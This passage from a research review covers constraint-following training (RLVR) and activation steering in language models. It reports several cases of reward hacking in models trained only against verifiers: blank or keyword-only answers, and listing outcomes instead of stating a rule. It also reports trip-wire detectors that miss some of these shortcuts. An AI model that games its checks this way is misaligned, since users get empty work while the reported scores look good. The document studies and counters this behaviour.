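They also compared the 180 pairs in which both stories met the same share of constraints. The stories from a single prompt were still more coherent, by 0.24 points, but they no longer had an advantage in craft, and the gradually built stories scored higher for originality. Selecting pairs this way may favour unusual tasks or models, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding constraints gradually damages coherence independently of the missed constraints. The two stories in each pair would still get the same constraint score.

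Three human raters scored 50 pairs and also found the single-prompt stories 0.53 points more coherent on average. They agreed poorly on individual stories, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.20 for coherence, but their averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the automatic ones. In a separate test on 30 pairs, an LLM judge agreed with a human rater 63% of the time on constraint following and only 40% of the time on overall writing quality.

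## What training on checkable constraints does to quality

Developers can also use verifiers during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's scores of the model's responses as the reward. This raises constraint satisfaction a lot, but when the verifier is the only source of reward, answer quality has repeatedly fallen.

### One step of training

Pyatkin and colleagues start from a model that can already answer requests and repeat four operations thousands of times:

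1. They take a request from a public collection and append one or more constraints, each with its own verifier. A list of known conflicts keeps contradictory constraints apart.
2. The model writes several responses to the prompt, 16 in their experiments.
3. The verifiers check every response, and the results determine its reward.
4. An update makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

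Most recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

Yoon and colleagues use the share of constraints met as the reward. With $n$ constraints in the prompt, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the response passes the verifier for constraint $i$ and 0 if it fails,

$$r_{\text{ver}}=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n}{n}$$

The request doesn't appear in the formula, so an answer with no content can earn the full reward. In the moon-phases example, a blank response scores 1 because it has fewer than 120 words and no commas.

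The usual training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. With $\bar r$ for their mean and $s$ for their standard deviation, the strength of the update for response $i$ depends on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Suppose the model samples the four responses from the moon example. A and B meet both constraints and score 1, while C and D meet only the word limit and score 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the normalized reward is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The update promotes the empty explanation as strongly as the good one and suppresses the good explanation with commas as strongly as the false one.

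Over many samples, training can favour empty answers because they are less likely to break a constraint. If commas are forbidden but a model still puts one after 1% of its words, an 88-word explanation has no commas 41% of the time, a 34-word one 71% of the time, and a one-word answer 99% of the time. A minimum length removes the advantage of short answers, but padding then becomes the easy way to comply.

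### The IFBench experiment

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because models had overfitted to the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, where some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. IFBench has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts based on requests from real chatbot users. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

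The researchers started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). They then trained it on the IFEval constraints and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench. The last row of the table adds a second reward, explained below.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
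| After RLVR with verifiers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with verifiers and a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The judged comparisons in AlpacaEval 2 use ordinary requests without the training constraints, so the 12-point fall can't come from having to obey them. The model's worse habits from training carried over to prompts without those constraints. Tests that score only content would hardly have revealed this, since accuracy on school maths fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%.

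The same recipe applied to the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B produced an even wider gap. That model scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above the trained Tülu model, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that RLVR damaged its answers, because the model had never had ordinary instruction tuning. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by IFBench alone would have picked the worse assistant.

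In one of the paper's examples, the task is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response must also have at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". An overtrained model wrote the five required words in bold over and over, without attempting the calculation.

### What a preference reward recovered

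To discourage such output, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. With $V$ for the verifier reward and $S$ for the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is about the average score the reward model gives. The new model avoided 10.3 of the 12.2 points that the verifier-only model lost on AlpacaEval 2. But it gained only 5.0 points on IFEval, compared with 11.1 for the verifier-only model, and 4.5 points on IFBench, compared with 19.1.

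The size of the bonus may explain why control fell so much. If $V$ is the share of constraints met, a good response that meets one constraint out of four scores 1.25, while a weak response that meets all four scores 0.5. The reward then does little to encourage meeting the harder constraints. If $V$ is instead the number of constraints met, the same two responses score 2 and 3.5, so the reward still favors compliance. The scale of the verifier reward therefore matters as much as whether a quality term is added.

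### Frontier models and the OLMo 3 checkpoints

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published the most thorough study of this problem so far. They first tested current frontier models on IFBench, measuring constraint satisfaction with the verifiers and response quality as the average score from three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models with higher satisfaction tended to have lower quality. All the models answered the requests well without a constraint, and those with the highest satisfaction lost the most quality when one was added.

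DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. Given only the request, it wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned the string of digits quoted earlier and scored 2.00. An explanation in five numbered points could have met the constraint, so the model could have avoided most of the loss.

The trend across models is weaker evidence of reward hacking than this example. Following a harsh constraint inherently lowers text quality, and models that don't follow it avoid that loss. Satisfaction and quality would therefore be somewhat negatively correlated even if every model wrote as well as it could.

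Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids part of this problem. Yoon and colleagues compared the checkpoints after DPO and after RLVR for three versions of OLMo 3, an openly released model family. In all three, constraint satisfaction was higher and response quality lower after RLVR.

However, instruction following was only one part of that RLVR stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, states that training of the 7B reasoning model also rewarded maths, code and two measures of general quality, and that both quality rewards rose steadily. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the constraint verifiers, but it suggests that adding quality rewards may not protect the quality of answers to prompts with constraints.

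### Five training runs with the verifier alone

To isolate the effect of the verifier reward, Yoon and colleagues trained models in five settings: Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without private reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

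One prompt was to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model wrote four definitions but ignored the format. After RLVR, it wrote the four names with "!?!?" in front of each and defined none of them. The constraint result went from fail to pass, and the quality score fell from 5 to 1.

On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Some of that loss could be inherent, because the original response was written without keeping to the format. On prompts where both the original and the trained model passed, quality fell by 1.26 points on average. This loss was avoidable, because the original model had already written a compliant text that scored higher.

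Constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models, showed both the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses of quality after training. Responses to them also became much shorter, which makes sense because every extra word is another chance to break a rule about words.

### How much the judge's prompt distorts the drop

The quality judge's prompt still asks about conformity to constraints that the judge can't see, so the reported drop could be too large or too small.

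The measured 1.55-point drop in quality would be too large if the judge treated the effects of a constraint as mistakes. A judge that doesn't know about the "!?!?" rule may well dislike the symbols, and the trained models produced more such text because they complied 18 percentage points more often. But even a 2-point penalty on each additional compliant response would explain only $0.18\times2=0.36$ points of the drop. To explain all of it, the penalty would have to be 8.6 points on a scale that spans 9. Such penalties could explain somewhat more of the drop if responses that narrowly missed a constraint also looked odd.

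The 1.55-point drop would understate the decline in quality if the judge gave conformity a constant score because it couldn't see any constraints. If it also gave equal weight to conformity and the prompt's five other criteria, those five would have fallen by $1.55\times6/5=1.86$ points on average. This is only a rough estimate, because judges don't average criteria so neatly.

When a prompt's responses passed both before and after training, both contain the effects of the same constraint, so the penalty for odd features should mostly cancel. Quality on these prompts still fell by 1.26 points. The penalty therefore makes the exact size of the drop uncertain, probably by a few tenths of a point, but can't account for most of it. It could distort the frontier results more, because they compare constrained responses with unconstrained ones that have no odd features.

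Three other benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, score responses against lists of criteria, so they avoid the faulty prompt. Across five models and nine measures, verifier-only training improved 14 of the 45 scores. On ComplexBench's "utility" criteria, Tülu 3's score fell from 58.9 to 50.0. But Qwen3 4B with reasoning improved on six of the nine measures, so the effect varies a lot between models.

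### Damage to other tasks

Training on constraints can also change how a model approaches mathematics. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on constraint verifiers and then gave them competition problems. The models increasingly opened with an answer instead of a step-by-step derivation. The share of problems they solved at least once fell, whether they had 4 attempts or 32.

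The models' predictions changed most at the first token of the response, and changing the opening changed how often the models found a correct answer. The models therefore seem to have kept much of their mathematical ability but used it less often. The small loss on school maths for Tülu 3 doesn't contradict this, because those problems are much easier. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

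Incomplete verifiers cause similar trouble outside instruction following. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models trained with RLVR listed the direction of each train separately, which satisfied the verifier without stating any rule. The non-RLVR models they tested didn't do this, although the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

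### Rewarding text that fits the request

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). The verifier reward covers only one of the two terms in their Bayes decomposition. Within limits, CALIF restores the other term, which is the probability of the response given the request alone.

Before training, the starting model writes two responses for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The software then computes the average log-probability per token of each response, given the prompt without the constraints. Let $\ell_0$ be the result for the constrained response and $\ell_1$ the result for the unconstrained one. Normally $\ell_0$ is lower, because a constraint forces the model into less expected wording.

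During training, the software computes the same average, $\ell$, for each new response. When $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}}+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}}>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

A response between the bounds that meets no constraint scores 0. Suppose $\ell_0=-1.6$ and $\ell_1=-0.7$, and three responses meet every constraint. One that hardly relates to the request, with an average of −5, scores 1. One that answers it in fairly natural wording, with an average of −1, scores 1.1. One that keeps repeating a phrase, with an average of −0.2, scores 0.

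The lower bound comes from the model's own attempt at the same constrained prompt, so a response can earn the bonus without being as natural as an unconstrained answer. Even a tiny bonus can affect training because GRPO compares responses within a group. When every response passes, the bonus can be the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. This probably explains why bonuses as small as 0.001 also preserved quality.

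Across the five settings, CALIF raised average satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality ended slightly above its starting value, at 4.59. The gain in satisfaction was 43% of the gain from training with verifiers alone. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 scores on the three criteria-based benchmarks. In pairwise comparisons, the judge preferred CALIF's responses to those of the verifier-only models 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half.

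On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF, compared with 2.05 with verifiers alone. This comparison may overstate CALIF's advantage, because fewer prompts went from fail to pass with CALIF, and these may have been the easier ones.

### Why a direct likelihood reward produced repetition

It would be simpler to give every compliant response a bonus that grows with its probability. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 1.7B, and the model learned to repeat itself. Repetition pays here for the same reason that it lowers perplexity. If a sentence averages −1.5 per token and each copy of it averages −0.1, the sentence followed by four copies averages

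$$\frac{-1.5+4\times(-0.1)}{5}=-0.38$$

The response now looks much more probable but contains nothing new. In the experiment, the average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.71 to 0.18. The table compares this reward with CALIF and versions of CALIF that lack one of its bounds.

| Reward for Qwen3 1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
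|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifiers and direct likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The lower bound keeps responses from shrinking as they do with verifiers alone, and the upper bound keeps them from growing longer and worse.

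CALIF measures only how typical an answer is of the starting model, so its bounds can include a false explanation in natural wording and exclude an excellent one in unusual wording. Yoon and colleagues assume that the starting model already answers the request well, which is doubtful for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an average quality of about 4. In the experiments, CALIF held quality steady but hardly raised it.

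### Intent checks and trip wires

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate LLM judge, IntentCheck, to check whether each response does what the user wanted. In one example, a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, such as "<<title>>", and a model can satisfy a simple verifier by returning "<<title>>" itself. IntentCheck extracts the purpose of the request and answers yes or no on whether the response fulfills it. A response earns a reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and all the constraint checks, so meeting the constraints can't make up for a missing answer.

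They measure hacking separately with trip wires, which are test prompts designed to elicit known shortcuts. Simple rules detect four patterns in the responses: copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and section markers with nothing under them. The hack rate is the share of these prompts whose response contains at least one pattern. It is not part of the reward, so the model gets no training signal for evading the detector.

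IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with only program-based checks, the rate peaked at 65.74%. A configuration without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate, so IFEval did not detect the hacking.

With the full method, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval and from 52.0% to 56.1% on FollowBench, where GPT-4o judges the open-ended answers. Its average over 12 general benchmarks hardly changed. The model also rose from 18.3 to 30.7 on WildBench, a test of answers to real users' requests. This result is less convincing because the WildBench judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, also judged responses during training, so the 7B model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

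The trip wires can detect only the shortcuts that Guo and colleagues listed. The one-word answer "config", from Yoon and colleagues' earlier example, matches none of the four patterns. A low hack rate is therefore evidence that the model isn't using those shortcuts, but a separate quality score is still needed to detect thin answers. IntentCheck has a similar limit because its verdict is yes or no, so a barely adequate answer scores the same as an excellent one.

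### The same failure in a production model

The problem also appeared when T-Tech, a Russian company, trained a model for more than 200 internal applications. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues report in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) that verifier-only training quickly raised the reward while responses became much shorter. In one example, the prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans did, and required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters on seven lines and never gave the answer, 50.

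They adopted the preference reward of Pyatkin and colleagues but replaced the fixed threshold of 7 with a separate one for each prompt: the average reward-model score of eight responses to that prompt from a much larger model. This standard is fairer because the larger model has to meet the constraint too. A response loses reward for scoring below that average, so the penalty comes closer to covering only the avoidable loss of quality.

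They compared this threshold with penalties based on length, an LLM judge and other reference responses. The threshold scored highest on a Russian version of IFEval, meeting 80.2% of individual constraints, against 79.4% for the length penalty and 76.4% for the judge. But this test measures only whether constraints are met, so it can't show which penalty preserves quality best.

Tsymboi and colleagues got mixed quality results for the larger model they deployed. After training with the new threshold, its score in a judged comparison on public prompts rose from 92.5 to 94.9, but its score on the company's own requests fell from 66.0 to 64.3. They then merged its weights with those of two models trained for general quality and for using software tools, which raised the score on the company's requests to 69.6. Training a separate model on each reward before merging avoided the interference that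 occurred when they trained on all the rewards at once.

### Weighing the remedies

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but it mostly works by preventing the model from learning. In Yoon and colleagues' test on Qwen3 1.7B, the penalty that kept quality at its original level raised satisfaction only from 22.2 to 23.0. Wei and colleagues found that the penalty that best preserved mathematical ability allowed the smallest gains in instruction following. Guo and colleagues found high hack rates even with a KL penalty.

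The other remedies add information about the answer. Yoon and colleagues compared two sources of this information by replacing CALIF's likelihood bonus with an equal bonus for responses that an LLM judge scored above a threshold.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: satisfaction | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3 4B with reasoning: satisfaction | Qwen3 4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
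| The starting model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3 30B as judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

CALIF gave the highest satisfaction for both models, and the stronger judge gave the highest quality. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation. CALIF also takes fewer resources, since it needs no second model or written judgments. It suits a developer whose starting model already answers well and who mainly wants to avoid making it worse. A judge or reward model is better if the answers need to improve, provided a different judge does the final evaluation.

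*VerIF* (2025) includes a reasoning model in the reward to judge soft constraints that programs can't check. Removing this judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%, so it helped with control. But a judge that checks only the listed constraints, like a verifier, doesn't reward usefulness unless one of those constraints requires it.

More of the same training data won't close that gap. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of RLVR training does not help detect wrong responses that the verifier accepted. The moon example illustrates this, because responses A and B get the same reward however often the verifier runs. The paper proposes auditing some of the responses, labeling them as correct or incorrect, and using those labels to correct the updates. In instruction following, auditors should concentrate on the responses that passed, since empty answers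 that were rewarded will be among them.

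## Steering a model's activations and the cost in text quality

Unlike training on verifiers, which permanently changes a model's weights, activation steering changes only its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. Dathathri and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2019, but their method had to calculate a new change to the activations at every step. Many later methods find one direction for a concept in advance and reuse it for every response.

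### Finding a direction and adding it

Each layer of a model produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. Steering treats this list as a point in space and assumes that moving the point in a certain direction makes a certain concept more prominent in the text. Scherbakov and colleagues find the direction with a method called difference-in-means, or DiffMean:

1. Language models write 1,000 stories that express a concept, such as hardiness, and 1,000 matching stories that express its opposite, helplessness.
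2. The model to steer reads all the stories, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
3. They average the activations for each set of stories, subtract one average from the other and rescale the difference to length 1.
4. While the model writes a response, they add this direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activations at that layer for every new token.

With $h$ for the original activation, $\hat v$ for the direction, $\bar n$ for the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ for the strength, the steered activation is

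$$h'=h+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat v$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (3, 1) for hardiness and (1, 1) for helplessness. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. If activations at this layer typically have length 4, a strength of 0.25 adds (1, 0), so (2, 3) becomes (3, 3). A negative strength moves the activation towards helplessness.

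In one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote short posts on whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances. At a steering strength of 0.5, it said that anyone can do so with determination and the right resources, while at −0.5 it said that people born into poverty rarely rise above it.

### Strength and the curve it traces

The response hardly changes if the steering strength is too low, and the text breaks down if it is too high. Running the same prompts at many strengths therefore gives a method's whole curve of quality against control instead of a single point.

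Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, increased the steering strength until the output became incoherent. For text, the requested concept was most often recognisable at 40% of the tested range, where fluency was still about three quarters of its unsteered level. At higher strengths, fluency fell sharply and the concept was recognisable less often. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose joint score peaked at moderate strengths.

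The best steering strength depends on the method, the model and the concept, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually find it by ad hoc tuning. A poorly chosen strength can therefore make a method look bad.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Earlier benchmarks tested a few steering methods on small, specialised tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts, using the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from 2024. Most methods learned each concept from 144 example responses, half of which expressed it. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

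Each steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept. The judge rated every response from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, and the joint score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and reported the joint score on the other five, so the test prompts didn't influence the choice. But with only five responses per strength to go on, they may have picked a poor strength for some methods by chance and so lowered those methods' scores.

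The table averages the joint scores over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Type | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning baseline | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning baseline | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering, direction learned by training | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | Steering, difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
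| SAE | Steering, feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Prompting was clearly ahead on the larger model, while none of the steering methods in the table benefited from the extra size. For every steering method, raising the strength steadily lowered the instruction-following score.

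Some of that loss is unavoidable because the concepts are unrelated to the instructions. Even a skilled writer would struggle to work the concept "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures" into an explanation of the moon's phases without digressing. But prompting was tested on the same concepts, so where it expresses a concept equally well and produces a better response, the extra loss from steering was avoidable.

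A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily make a model produce it. A linear probe distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it almost as well as DiffMean did (0.940 against 0.942, where 1 is perfect), but its joint score for steering was only 0.10.

### SteerScope's wider set of side effects

AxBench measures the damage from steering only through relevance and fluency. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects:

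| Area | Side-effect metrics |
|---|---|
| Open-ended text | Fluency, relevance to the instruction |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Exam questions (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy maths problems (MATH) |
| Checkable constraints | IFEval |
| Safety and reliability | Truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones |

The remaining three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

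Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. Eight steering methods, like DiffMean, derive a direction or another change without training it to produce the right output. Nine learn the intervention by training. Two use an auxiliary network to create an intervention from a description of the concept. The other four, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, are baselines.

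For each side-effect metric, they divide the loss caused by steering by the width of the metric's scale, and then average the eleven results. If $b_j$ is the unsteered score on metric $j$, $a_j$ the steered score and $r_j$ the width of the scale,

$$\text{composite side effect}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{b_j-a_j}{r_j}$$

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

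No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also having a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token, came closest. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively. A-PSR beats the prompt on AxBench's joint score, so which method looks better overall depends on which side effects are counted.

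Prompting does less damage to text quality than A-PSR but also expresses the concept less strongly, so someone who needs the concept to be as prominent as possible could still reasonably choose A-PSR.

A-PSR also needs more data. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, it improved the joint score by 0.63 on the 2B model and 0.91 on the 9B model, less than the prompt's improvements of 0.79 and 1.06. DiffMean had a smaller effect, but much of it remained with only a few examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain DiffMean's weak results.

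### What equal weighting hides

Five of the composite's eleven equally weighted metrics measure safety and reliability, and one measures fluency. A hypothetical method that turned every response into gibberish but left the other ten metrics unchanged would have a composite of at most $1/11\approx0.09$, which is better than A-PSR's.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depends on weighting the metrics equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. They counted how often another method had both a higher concept score and a smaller composite than the prompt. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws. When a few metrics received most of the weight, it happened in 11% of draws for the 2B model and 8% for the 9B model. The result is therefore robust for someone who cares about many kinds of damage, but less so for someone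 who cares about one or two.

Readers interested in writing can look at relevance and fluency directly. SteerScope gives these scores for 50 concepts at one strength per method. Here they are for English instructions on the 9B model, as changes from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scales:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
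| Fixed prompt with the concept's name filled in | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Every steering method with a larger concept gain than the tailored prompt also lost more relevance and more fluency, so its combined quality loss was larger however the two are weighted. If only fluency mattered, the fixed prompt would dominate the tailored one, but the fixed prompt is also a prompt, not a steering method.

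If the 50 concepts behind these scores are typical, relevance and fluency contribute about 0.014 of A-PSR's composite score of 0.12 on the 9B model. Most of the measured damage is to knowledge, reasoning, constraint following or safety, so the composite alone is weak evidence about text quality.

### Other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2B model in the same language, first for English and then averaged over the other four languages.

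| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 |

In the other languages, HyperSteer and DiffMean expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but the damage to the text at least roughly doubled. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. The concept is not always preserved across languages, as the FLAS results show. A developer who tuned the strength on English prompts and then checked only the concept score in Korean would miss most of the damage to relevance and fluency.

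SteerScope's summary score for this test, retention, is the gain in the joint score in the other languages divided by the gain in English. A method that barely works can have high retention. On the 9B model, a linear probe had the highest retention, 123%, because its gain was 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages. The tailored prompt retained 95% of its English gain of 1.03.

### When the concept score rises and the text falls apart

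Castillo, Liu and colleagues published complete sweeps of steering strength in *Steerable by Design* (November 2026). They used DiffMean to steer an instruction-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, and compared it with Mancelle-3B, which they had trained from scratch to accept steering.

Throughout its conditional pretraining, Mancelle-3B received a separate input indicating which features the next stretch of text would contain, and it learned to rely on this input. To steer the model, the researchers set the input to features of the chosen concept. The quality score below is the harmonic mean of the instruction-following and fluency scores, and all scores run from 0 to 2.

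| Strength factor | DiffMean: concept | DiffMean: quality | Mancelle-3B: concept | Mancelle-3B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

As the steering factor increased from 0.2 to 0.4, DiffMean's concept score rose by 0.32 points and its quality score fell by 0.76. At a factor of 4, the text was incoherent, but the concept score was still rising. This can happen because AxBench's concept prompt includes an instruction to ignore grammar and coherence, so a jumble of words about electrical circuits can still score well. Human raters were generally more lenient about fluency than this study's judge, but in a sample of 150 ratings they never gave the top score to a text that the judge scored 0.

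The concept score doesn't always keep rising with steering strength. On SmolLM3 3B, another small open model, DiffMean's concept score peaked at 0.92 and fell to 0.27 at the highest strength, when quality was 0.01. Incoherent output can therefore get either a high or a low concept score.

Mancelle-3B's concept score rose from 0.37 to 1.31 between steering factors of 3 and 6, while quality fell only from 1.30 to 1.19. Steering factors aren't comparable between Mancelle-3B and DiffMean, so the fair comparison is at equal concept scores. At a concept score of about 1.0, quality was 1.23 for Mancelle-3B and 0.06 for DiffMean. The sweep ended while Mancelle-3B's concept score was still rising, so we don't know at what factor its text would break down.

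The two models also differ in their pretraining data and architecture. A smaller experiment with matched data and training again favoured conditional pretraining, so those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Pretraining may not be necessary for a good trade-off, though. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia model on responses written around a given concept, with an instruction in the prompt naming the concept. The fine-tuned model scored 1.61 for concept and 1.35 for quality, better than Mancelle-3B on both. They point out that this comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it received the concept in the same form during training and testing.

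### The case for steering

The simplest argument for steering is that its strength can be adjusted continuously, unlike a prompt's. A writer who wants a slightly gloomier story can raise the strength a little at a time. Strong settings can also be useful. In the 9B results above, A-PSR and the fixed prompt expressed the concept about equally strongly, but A-PSR lost 0.20 points of relevance while the prompt lost 0.51. A-PSR lost more fluency, and a better prompt might close the relevance gap, but here steering is a reasonable option at a level of control that the tailored prompt didn't reach.

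Some steering methods lose quality less steeply than DiffMean. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of the steering methods at any given level of instruction following. Yang and colleagues likewise found that learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than directions computed without training. They suggest that training helps because it accounts for the effect on the model's output, which averaging activations doesn't do.

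Xenos and colleagues report that their method reached concept scores on AxBench that none of their baselines reached at any level of fluency. One baseline was slightly better where fluency was highest, so the choice of method still depends on how much fluency a user will give up. In their tests on emotions, they counted only steering strengths whose output scored above a threshold for both fluency and relevance. Raising that threshold from 75 to 90 out of 100 reduced the measured improvement from two simple steering methods by more than 90 percentage points, and the improvement from their own method by 64 points.

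Weak steering sometimes improves scores unrelated to the concept. On the 2B model, steering at some low strengths raised accuracy on exam questions. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, which they take as evidence that the concept and the ability share part of the model's internal representation. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gains that became losses than for those that disappeared, so some steering effects are probably specific to the concept rather than general damage.

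Supporters also object to the prompting baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that it can seem unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. The results support this, since prompting gave a concept score of only 0.45 on Pythia, compared with about 1.2 on two models with much more instruction training. For someone choosing a tool, though, it doesn't matter why prompting works better.

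Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it used poorly labelled features. They matched features to topics using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. They kept only the best matches, so the result applies only to concepts that have a good matching feature.

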